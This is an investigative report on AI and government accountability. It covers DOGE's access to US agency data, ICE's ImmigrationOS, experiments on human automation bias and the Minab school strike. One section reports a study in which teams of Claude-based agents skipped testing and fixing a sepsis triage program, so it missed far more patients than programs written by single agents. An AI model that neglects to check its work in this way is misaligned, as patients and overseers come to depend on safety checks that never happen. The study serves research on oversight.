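On 20 January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and ordered agencies to give its central office full access to their unclassified records and systems. On 20 March he also ordered them to remove "information silos" by sharing and consolidating data. DOGE teams gained access to payment, personnel and benefit systems within weeks of the first order, and lawsuits and whistleblower complaints followed. Investigators have since learned a lot about some of these systems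 and almost nothing about others, depending largely on which records survived and who would hand them over.

GAO's auditors learned the most at the Treasury, where an administrator accidentally gave an employee on the department's DOGE team the power to change data in a system that agencies use to submit payments. The employee was supposed to have read-only access. *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) reports that the mistake lasted about a day. The auditors compared the access that managers had approved with what the account could do, then read the logs of its actions. They found no sign that the employee had changed anything.

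The same audit found that the employee had emailed unencrypted payment information to two DOGE staff at another agency without approval. The bureau's software mainly scanned for personal data sent outside the government, so it did not block the message. The bureau had kept evidence of the email, but officials noticed it only after the employee had left, too late to stop the transfer or question the sender. The bureau had fully implemented five of the 14 controls that GAO examined.

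Internal logs at the Social Security Administration eventually showed that a sworn statement was wrong. A federal court barred the agency's DOGE team from personal data on 20 March 2025, and the agency's acting head declared that the agency had revoked all access as of 24 March. In fact, one team member had searched the agency's master file of Social Security numbers until about 9.30 on the morning of 24 March, and access ended at about noon. Government lawyers corrected this and other statements in a January 2026 notice to the court, which Swift (2026), a lawyer for the other side, forwarded to the appeals court. The agency says it believed its statements when it made them. The legal scholar Vladeck counts six material misrepresentations in the government's statements to the court.

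The notice shows how little evidence remains once data leaves a logged system. The agency established that another team member, who received access to ten sets of personal data after the court's order, never used that access. It could not yet tell whether anyone had viewed personal data through a call-centre account that stayed open for two months. For ten days in March, team members had also shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company whose servers the agency had not approved. The agency does not know what they shared or whether it is still on those servers.

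Search logs would not have shown the most serious item, a "Voter Data Agreement" that a team member had signed with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. The agency discovered the agreement in November 2025 during an unrelated review, and it has seen no evidence that anyone gave the group Social Security data.

Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, made a separate allegation in August 2025. He alleged that a DOGE engineer asked in June for a copy of the master file in a private cloud (Michigan Public, 2025). One official approved the project, writing "I accept all risk" in a document quoted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Put Critical Social Security Data at Risk, Whistle-Blower Says*. According to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. John Larson, the complaint states that apparently nobody tracked who opened the copy. Washington Examiner's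 *Social Security Administration rejects whistleblower complaint of DOGE-related leak* reports that the agency was "not aware of any compromise". Both statements could be true, since an agency that does not track access would probably not notice a theft.

The January notice confirms the use of Cloudflare in March, which Borges had also reported, but does not mention the June copy. American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the notice as seemingly confirming the complaint. American Oversight, which litigates for public records, sued in November 2026 for emails that might settle the matter.

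The National Labor Relations Board and a member of its IT department disagree about whether DOGE staff had access to the board's systems at all. Daniel Berulis, who worked in the department, told Congress in April 2025 that DOGE engineers had arrived in early March and demanded accounts with almost unlimited powers. *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (McLaughlin, 2025) reports his claim that IT staff proposed creating the accounts in a way that would track their use, and were told to keep out of the way. Berulis then saw about 10 gigabytes of data leave the network. The logs for this outbound traffic were missing, and some actions could be traced only to a "deleted account". The board denied that DOGE had requested or received access, and said that its own investigation had found no breach.

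GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) concludes that two DOGE staff assigned to the board never signed in to its IT systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025. The auditors left out March because the board's inspector general was already investigating it. They relied on surviving sign-in logs for the main network accounts. The board had deleted the accounts for individual systems before GAO asked to see them, so the auditors could not verify how much access each person had received.

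Wired's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) treats this deletion as the loss of the records that would show what DOGE staff did. GAO's notes support a narrower conclusion, because closing an unused account a month after an assignment ends is routine, and the sign-in logs support the finding that nobody used the account. Neither GAO's finding nor the deletion helps establish what happened in March. The inspector general's inquiry, which began by May 2025, was still open in July 2026.

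Elsewhere, GAO auditors could not get the records they needed. GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) covers six agencies. Four reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but gave GAO too little information to determine what the teams could do in them. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's questions about access. Two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, 2026). The audit took 18 months (FedScoop, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, 2026).

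GAO also had trouble finding out who worked for DOGE. For another review, it obtained details of about 60 staff from nine agencies and identified nearly 150 more from court filings and other public sources, according to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*. Even with a complete log, an auditor would need a staff list to know which accounts belonged to DOGE.

### The immigration platform

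The federal platform that most resembles Maven in purpose is ImmigrationOS, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is building to find particular people and act on them. In April 2025, ICE awarded Palantir about $30 million for the platform by adding to an existing contract for case management software. The agency's published justification lists three functions: choosing whom to arrest first, tracking people who leave the country on their own, and following each case from identification to removal. ICE wanted a prototype by September 2025, and the contract runs until September 2027.

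In the justification, ICE explains that it chose Palantir without competition mainly because the company already ran its case system and could deliver quickly. The document does not set an acceptable rate of false matches or describe how a person could correct one. ICE may have such rules elsewhere, since a contract justification is not the usual place for them. But an outsider cannot use documents of this kind to work out which database led officers to a particular address.

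Social Security data was already moving to the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, in early March 2025. According to the January notice, a DOGE team member emailed the department an encrypted file and copied a senior DOGE adviser. The Social Security Administration had approved some release of data to the department. It believes the file contained the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but it has not been able to open the file to check.

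The department also joins records to look for non-citizens who vote. According to American Oversight, a whistleblower alleged in 2026 that officers had only a few minutes for each case and had to decide difficult questions of identity and citizenship using questionable data. If this is true, they had about as long as the gate officer, who had four minutes. The allegation remains unproven, and American Oversight has sued for the quotas and for records that identify the data.

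### Whether anyone told the people affected

Lawmakers can weaken an outside regulator's orders. Europol, the EU's police agency, stores and analyses large datasets that national police forces send to it. In 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for EU bodies, found that Europol was keeping such data without having established whether the people in it had any link to crime. In January 2022 the regulator ordered Europol to sort new data within six months and delete whatever it could not sort, but allowed a year for data it already held. That June, EU lawmakers changed Europol's rules so that it could keep using much of the older data. The regulator challenged the change in court, but in 2023 the judges ruled that it had no right to bring the case.

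The lawmakers acted openly and voters can judge them for it, which is a form of accountability. But this did nothing for a witness or passer-by whose phone number was in one of the files. That person would have had to suspect their number was there and ask.

Agron Hasbajrami learned that he was in a database only because the government prosecuted him. He pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge in 2012, and two years later, while he was in prison, the government disclosed that some of its evidence came from Section 702. A federal court eventually held that the FBI needs a warrant to search this data for an American, even if the agencies collected it lawfully, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The judge let the evidence stand because the agents had acted in good faith. People whom the FBI searches for but never charges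 generally receive no such notice.

The Robodebt victims could complain because the government had written to each of them. Agencies could also notify people after each search of their records, or after each refusal based on another agency's data, delaying the notice if an investigation is under way. Notices would also involve people who know the correct facts and have a reason to check the record, such as the electrician, who could have told the base in one phone call that he had never faced a weapons charge.

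## What experiments and interviews show about people checking AI output

The base relied on an officer, rather than the electrician himself, to catch the mistake in his file. Most rules on government AI depend on a similar reviewer, and they protect people only if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong.

Reviewers can trust software too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion), and both errors have led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries misidentified aircraft and three people died. The crews normally left the system on its automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the opposite example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting what the paper describes as a correct identification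 by the ship's computer.

### How often people adopt a machine's mistake

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each did ten timed rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after participants gave an answer, an AI algorithm or a human analyst recommended one, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs.

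Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. On average, participants could barely tell the aircraft apart in the five practice rounds, getting 2.65 right when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice.

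Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, when the AI recommended the wrong answer, cadets switched to it about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was a person or a machine. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, which is sensible as long as the description of the testing is true.

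The researchers think military training probably helped but say they cannot prove it. They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than bias. This figure is probably much too high, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and had nothing to change. The cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they received AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 = 519).

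These results allow a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. In the practice rounds, cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52 per cent. If they were equally accurate in the test, then out of 100 wrong recommendations, cadets would start with the right answer in 77 cases and abandon it in eight, catching 69 errors. The public would catch 34. Of the 31 errors cadets missed, 23 would come from misreading the aircraft themselves and only eight from deferring to the machine. The test rounds were harder than the practice rounds, so the true catch rates were probably lower.

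The gate officer is less able to check the AI's output than either group was. Both groups could look at the aircraft and had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, but her screen does not show the merge.

Errors were also unusually easy to expect in the experiment, because about half of the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A matching model that is right for 99.6 per cent of visitors may therefore make an officer less alert. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey and received a tiny amount of course credit. They had no queue of sixty files and no superior who would punish a delay or a wrong refusal.

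### Soldiers at targeting screens

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to real work by using a replica of an AI system for military targeting. The researchers ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Shereshevsky, one of the three researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI. The gap was widest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

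Shereshevsky found no automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study measured willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to spot a wrong target. Someone who distrusts all AI recommendations will turn down good ones along with bad ones. For the same reason, the effect of the extra detail does not show that decisions became more accurate.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues measured how often 81 Australian officer cadets made the right choice about whether to shoot. Each cadet watched twelve short films in which an unknown person approached or walked past friendly soldiers. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and were allowed to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films had labels like those of a vision model, and some of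 these labels were wrong. Whether the labels were correct, wrong or absent made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets chose correctly.

This result is reassuring about the wrong labels but not about the correct ones, because the cadets needed help. In one series of clearer films, the published estimates imply that they chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the person carried a rifle but only about 29 per cent when the person carried a camera, so they seem to have fired at most of the people with cameras. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have ignored the labels because they had been warned that labels could be wrong, or because they trusted their own eyes more. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

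Surveys of senior officers also show caution. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions. In an earlier survey, described in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he gave each officer nine randomised scenarios and found that they doubted the value of working with machines in a major war. Both surveys measured trust, but an officer who says she distrusts AI may still approve its output when busy.

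Accounts from real operations, mostly by journalists, are harder to reconcile with aversion. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that soldiers spent only a few seconds approving targets AI had suggested. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about Lavender, a system Israel used to identify suspected militants in Gaza, were probably wrong on this point. They think its use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

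Even if that is right, it does not show that individual reviewers checked carefully. A soldier may approve targets quickly because a commander has accepted an error rate and wants a fast pace, whatever the soldier thinks of the software. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures can tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves. Experiments on individual volunteers cannot detect this kind of failure. The person to question is whoever wrote the procedure.

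### Checking what a language model writes

A reader can check an AI system's label on an aircraft against the picture beside it, but may have nothing to compare an AI-written summary with. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that fluent, persuasive text can make people rely on a language model more than they should. There is much less evidence on officials who read such summaries than on ordinary users.

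*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested whether people can find mistakes in plans and drafts written by AI. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors, and participants' judgements were generally less accurate on those. The experiment also tested prompts meant to make people think harder. After statistical adjustment, participants given a prompt about the AI's assumptions were the least accurate, below those given no prompt, and participants given a "what if" prompt were the most accurate. Most of the differences in overreliance were too small to rule out chance. An agency that adds a prompt such as "Have you considered the assumptions?" should therefore test whether it helps before counting it as a safeguard.

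*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) suggests that in some fields users might defer to a model to protect themselves from blame for errors. The study did not test this, but it matters for any rule that threatens reviewers with penalties. A gate officer who overrules the system and lets in someone dangerous is plainly at fault, but if she follows it and turns away an innocent electrician, she can say she did what the system recommended. Heavier penalties could then lead her to defer more instead of checking more carefully.

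### Whom people blame

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments, with a representative sample of the US public, about a drone strike that killed civilians by mistake. The more autonomous the machine was, the less people blamed its military operator. Decision-support systems are less autonomous because a person approves the action, so the public would probably still put much of the blame on that person, even if they pointed to the system's output.

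In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), about 160 people rated the developer, on average, as more of a cause of the harm (70.9) than the AI (63.9) or the human user (62.0). They also rated the developer as the most blameworthy of the three and the best able to foresee the harm. The experiment varied how much agency the AI had, and the ratings depended strongly on this, so the same people might rank the parties differently for a simple matching model and for an agent that plans its own steps.

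Explaining a machine does not necessarily help people decide whom to blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found in experiments that people blamed a machine's developer slightly more when the machine led to a patient's death than when it did less harm. Making the machine explainable did not by itself increase blame for the machine, its developer or its user. Explanations may help a platform's reviewers, but an agency should not expect them to direct the public's attention to the responsible office.

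Little of this evidence concerns commanders, and survey answers are a poor guide to what institutions do. After US forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military punished some of the personnel involved. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) objects that nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the human and technical systems that led to the attack, and treats the case as an example of the moral crumple zone.

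### What engineers think they are responsible for

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers accepted that AI could cause harm, but nearly always saw preventing it as the job of someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

One engineer who had built machine-translation demonstrations from existing parts did not think it was his job to deal with bias in the translations, because the next engineer would know about the problem and "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another compared himself to someone who sells pipe-making equipment to a customer who uses the pipes for gun barrels. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users, since this let him "turn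 a blind eye to certain social aspects". A researcher working for the military worried more about measurable bias inside weapons software than about whom his customers would choose to aim at.

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that engineers can work on one part without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large systems manageable, and no platform with dozens of suppliers could do without it. But it also means that an engineer who removes a date from an interface has no particular reason to find out who uses it. Ethics questionnaires do little to correct this when they ask engineers about matters outside their knowledge or authority. One engineer could not say how his team's data was stored, because another department handled storage.

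Engineers sometimes did act when they saw how people would use their work. A client asked one computer-vision team to track objects in a clothing factory. An engineer on the team watched the client's videos, saw people working from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and realised that the system would count their short breaks as idleness. Her team kept delaying the project until the client withdrew. Other engineers worried about their reputation, or wanted their employer to tell them where their software was used. Showing the interface's engineers how a targeting team uses the date field might therefore achieve more than another questionnaire.

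Twenty-seven people, some recruited through the researchers' contacts, cannot represent the whole industry, and what engineers say in an interview may differ from what they do. Developers interviewed earlier for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) showed the same pattern, since they wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility with the user. On a platform, mistakes can then go uncaught because the engineer expects the officer to catch them while the officer assumes that the engineer tested the model. The West Point cadets made a similar assumption when they followed advisers with "extensive testing" more often.

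### Teams of AI agents

Software agents can show the same behaviour. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave identical tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of nine, made up of one manager and eight programmers. All ran on Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both targets, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

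Teams usually did worse than single agents. With the most capable model, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, missing about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients in the test. The gap was about 35 points with two older models and five or less with the two weakest. The models ranked differently in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The most capable model had the smallest gap there, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

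The researchers used another AI model to read the agents' transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. The table gives the average effect of several arrangements across all five models. The last column gives the share of each gain that changes in these three steps account for.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
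|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 62% |

One of the eight coding agents was the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The written specification hardly affected how much the agents checked, and seems to have worked by making each of them more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. This gives some reason to doubt rules that depend on adding a reviewer.

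It is uncertain how far this applies to teams of people and software. Srinivasan and colleagues borrow diffusion of responsibility from research on people, including studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. *No One to Blame* (2026), a review of work on AI accountability, describes what amounts to the problem of many hands in organisations that use AI. But the agents may have stayed within their tasks because they were trained to follow instructions closely, while a human officer may do so because she is tired or fears her superior. Testing and fixing also explained the gap much less well in the news task.

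The experiment's results are less relevant to the matching and risk models at the gate, because neither can look beyond its own task and raise an alarm. They are more relevant to a platform where language-model agents pass work to one another and a person approves the final product. Naming that person safety lead might not have the same effect as in the experiment, where the lead was an agent that could inspect and change everything. A human lead might oversee hundreds of steps that finish within a minute, with no access to the suppliers' code.

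### Whether oversight rules help or harm

The policy scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that many of these policies do harm. He writes that the great majority of research suggests people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. Governments that assume they can, he argues, will feel safe adopting flawed systems, and the vendors and policymakers behind those systems will face less pressure to answer for the damage. In his account, the human reviewer makes the system look legitimate and takes the blame when it fails.

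The newer military experiments complicate Green's account of the evidence, because soldiers often distrusted AI or ignored it, but they do not show that the rules he criticises work. The Australian cadets resisted wrong labels but gained nothing from correct ones, so having a person work with the AI added little protection. Green's concern about legitimacy also applies to the gate, which passed its process audit even though half the refusals were wrong.

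Defenders of human review say it fails because agencies do it badly, and that reviewers with training, time and a real right to refuse would do better. The West Point results are the best evidence for training, since the cadets adopted the AI's mistakes less than half as often as the public. But all the cadets had volunteered for an officer's education, and a short course for a gate officer might not have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that designs work best when they make people verify the output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

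The case for more time is plausible but has little experimental support. CIGI's commentary *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that people deliberate less when recommendations arrive faster than they can question them. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also differed in how much of the aircraft was visible. More time would have helped the gate officer only if she had used it to call the court or open the original record.

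A right to refuse matters only if someone acts on the refusal. The safety lead in the agent experiment could repair a fault without asking permission, but human staff can often only report one. Before the Minab strike, analysts' warnings about outdated data reportedly went unheeded. Unless an agency also protects reviewers who slow down the work, some will not use the right.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, subject to public review. This would also suit defenders of human review, who could show that their training works. The base could get such evidence by testing the officer with invented contractors on an ordinary morning. If she caught nine out of ten, her approval would be a safeguard. If she caught one in ten, her approval would protect almost nobody, and the base would have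 to fix the matching model or stop using it to turn people away.

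## What investigations of air strikes could reconstruct

Armies cannot run such a test in a live campaign, so most evidence about how officers check real targets comes from strikes that went wrong. The fullest public record is of the American missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. But the Pentagon has kept its findings secret, so outsiders have had to rely on satellite images, videos and unnamed officials.

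The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* follows the morning hour by hour. Teachers heard at about 9.40 that bombs were falling on Tehran, then phoned parents and asked them to collect their children early. Several munitions then hit at least five buildings in a walled compound that the school shared with a Revolutionary Guard base, and the school collapsed. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, gives a different order of events, in which three missiles struck the compound. After the first, the principal moved the children to a prayer room and called parents, and the second hit that room.

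The order of the phone calls and the missiles matters because a pause between missiles might have given someone time to see the result of the first and hold back the rest. If the calls came before any missile, as AP found, they are not evidence of a pause. AP could not establish how many munitions hit the school. The ships that fired the missiles presumably have records of launch times that would show whether there was a pause.

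The death toll is also uncertain. On the first day, doctors estimated 108 bodies and warned that this was too low. Iranian state media soon reported 168 dead, and The New York Times (2026), citing Iranian officials, reported at least 175. Some later reports give 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Its list suggests that 168 was the total and that some reports mistook it for the number of children. Khaama Press' *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026) ("The Pentagon's investigation of the attack on the Minab school in Iran") gives 268 children, a figure that matches no other source and may be a misprint.

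### From the database entry to the missile

The school building once belonged to the base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the two, the watchtowers near the building disappeared, and three public entrances and a painted sports field appeared. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the military commands, still labelled the building a military target. Officers at Central Command used the DIA's data to create the coordinates. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) likewise traces the strike to the target list, so the missile seems to have hit the location the planners chose.

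The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The tool and the database therefore held contradictory accounts of the same building, and no software compared them.

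Others reviewed the building later without correcting the entry. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst's warning. Each revalidation presumably left a date and a name, so the Pentagon should be able to find out who confirmed the entry and what they looked at. The Decoder also cites a report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and would have shown the fence and the sports field. A careful look at it should have raised doubts, so its age alone would not explain the mistake.

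The databases also contained warnings. CNN reported on 7 July that senior commanders had bypassed alerts about outdated intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts appeared inside the Pentagon's target-development platform, and CNN's three sources said commanders ignored them for "expediency". A summary from China's state news agency, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* ("Sources: US struck Iranian girls' school because commanders ignored warnings of outdated intelligence") (袁, 2026), adds that both MIDB and MARS marked the information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use.

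Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats to US forces. Starting with these made sense because a launcher may move every day, but leaving the unchecked buildings on the list when time ran out is harder to defend.

The Pentagon's databases apparently detected expired data, as Singh, Cobbe and Norval had recommended, but people could use it anyway. None of the published accounts explains whether the software prompted the person who bypassed an alert to enter a name or a reason.

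*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that military lawyers also scrutinise Central Command's target list, and that reviewers normally look over each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who notices an anomaly can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. The military also keeps a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, but Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian harm, told AP that people there knew it was out of date. A lawyer who compared the target list with the no-strike list would therefore have been relying on two neglected records.

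| Link | Record | Who could see it | Public explanation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA entry | Old military label | DIA and Central Command's targeting staff | None; the DIA referred questions to the Pentagon |
| Analyst's note, 2019 | Changes at the site | Users of a separate tool | Unnamed officials only |
| Later revalidations | Presumably dates and names | Not published | None; Kaine asked for one in July |
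| Warnings about old data | Alerts in both databases | Target developers and, by CNN's account, senior commanders | Unnamed sources only |
| Approval | Target list and any notes from the legal review | Central Command | None |
| Strike | Launch records and damage assessments | Central Command, and the DIA in part | Hegseth has promised a report but no date |

By early December 2026, no named officer or official appears to have answered in public for any of these links.

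### How the account changed

The public learned all this in stages. Reuters reported on 5 March that American forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The analyst's note became public in June through a Bloomberg report. LampLighter posted the report's opening sentence on a news forum in *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* (2026). Bloomberg reported on the inquiry again in September, and Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, relayed that report in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026).

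| Date (2026) | Account | Sources | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | The New York Times | Officials and others briefed on the preliminary inquiry | The old DIA label; new technology an unlikely cause |
| 18 March | Albergotti | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Analysts missed changes in satellite images |
| June | Bloomberg | People familiar with the matter | The analyst's note and the unconnected systems |
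| 2 July | Associated Press | A serving and a former official, both unnamed, and Bryant | The note did not reach other agencies; the no-strike list was out of date |
| 7 July | CNN | Three unnamed people | Commanders bypassed warnings |
| September | Bloomberg | Officials involved in the inquiry | Several preventable failures, among them reliance on Maven and staff cuts |

These accounts are consistent, but they may not be independent, since the same few people could have spoken to several outlets. The old label is the best supported, because anyone can check the satellite images showing that the building had changed. Several news organisations reported the 2019 note. The bypassed warnings matter most for deciding who is to blame, but the evidence for them comes from CNN's three sources. Those sources described alerts about many Iranian targets and did not claim that anyone had warned a commander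 about a school.

Unnamed officials may also have interests in the matter. Someone at the DIA would prefer to blame commanders for ignoring its warnings, and someone at Central Command would prefer to blame the DIA for supplying bad data. Both accounts could be true, and only the databases' histories would show how much each failure contributed.

### Why "human error or AI error" is a poor question

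Many people immediately suspected AI because the press had already reported on the military's use of Maven and Claude. The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March said that investigators had looked into AI and thought it an unlikely cause. They attributed the strike to human error. Albergotti's sources argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search would have turned up the school. In the same month, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

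A platform's many models could have affected this target in different ways, although both sides in this debate treat AI as one thing that either chose the school or did not. A language model asked to summarise the file would probably have repeated the DIA's label, and a model that ranks targets would have relied on it too. A model that compares satellite images might have caught the new fence and prevented the mistake, if anyone had run it. Just Security says that if Maven took in the DIA's old codes unchecked, it may have given them a false appearance of analytical confidence. The published accounts do not establish whether it did.

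AI could also have contributed without processing the school's entry. A headquarters that uses Maven to strike hundreds of targets a day needs a very long target list. If leaders demanded more targets because the platform could handle them, the platform helped cause the rush in which analysts left old entries unchecked. CNN's sources blamed the rush on pressure from superiors and did not attribute it to the software. Bloomberg's mention of reliance on Maven could refer to this demand for more targets or to staff who skipped a check because they trusted what Maven displayed, and the two problems would need different fixes.

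A finding of "human error" would not identify a person either. In March investigators were examining the work of the DIA, Central Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the imagery. A more useful question is who could have stopped the strike at each step. The DIA could have corrected its entry. Whoever managed the analyst's tool could have connected it to the database. Commanders could have taken unchecked buildings off the list. The office in charge of the alerts could have made them block a target until a named officer signed an override. Signing would take seconds and would record who had accepted the risk.

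### The unpublished inquiry

Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a formal investigation would take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings to the command in April. According to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two, which establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its target, took about a week in this case. In the third, DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said this review almost always follows a notable strike, but nobody had ordered it by early July.

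The same sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews, so that only a handful of officers could read them. A US official gave Cohen a more favourable explanation, saying that the independent investigation had replaced the third stage because the DIA might itself be at fault, and that the findings needed further work because the failures went back years. It makes sense to keep the DIA from investigating itself. But officers were still choosing targets in Iran, and a warning about what had gone wrong could have helped them without revealing who had said what in an interview.

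About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings in July. Kaine asked seven questions, including how analysts can report a doubtful target, and set a deadline of 14 August. President Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited Bloomberg as saying that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report before 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since. Central Command has not announced any change to how it handles old entries or bypassed alerts, so it is not publicly known whether the fault that led to the Minab strike still exists.

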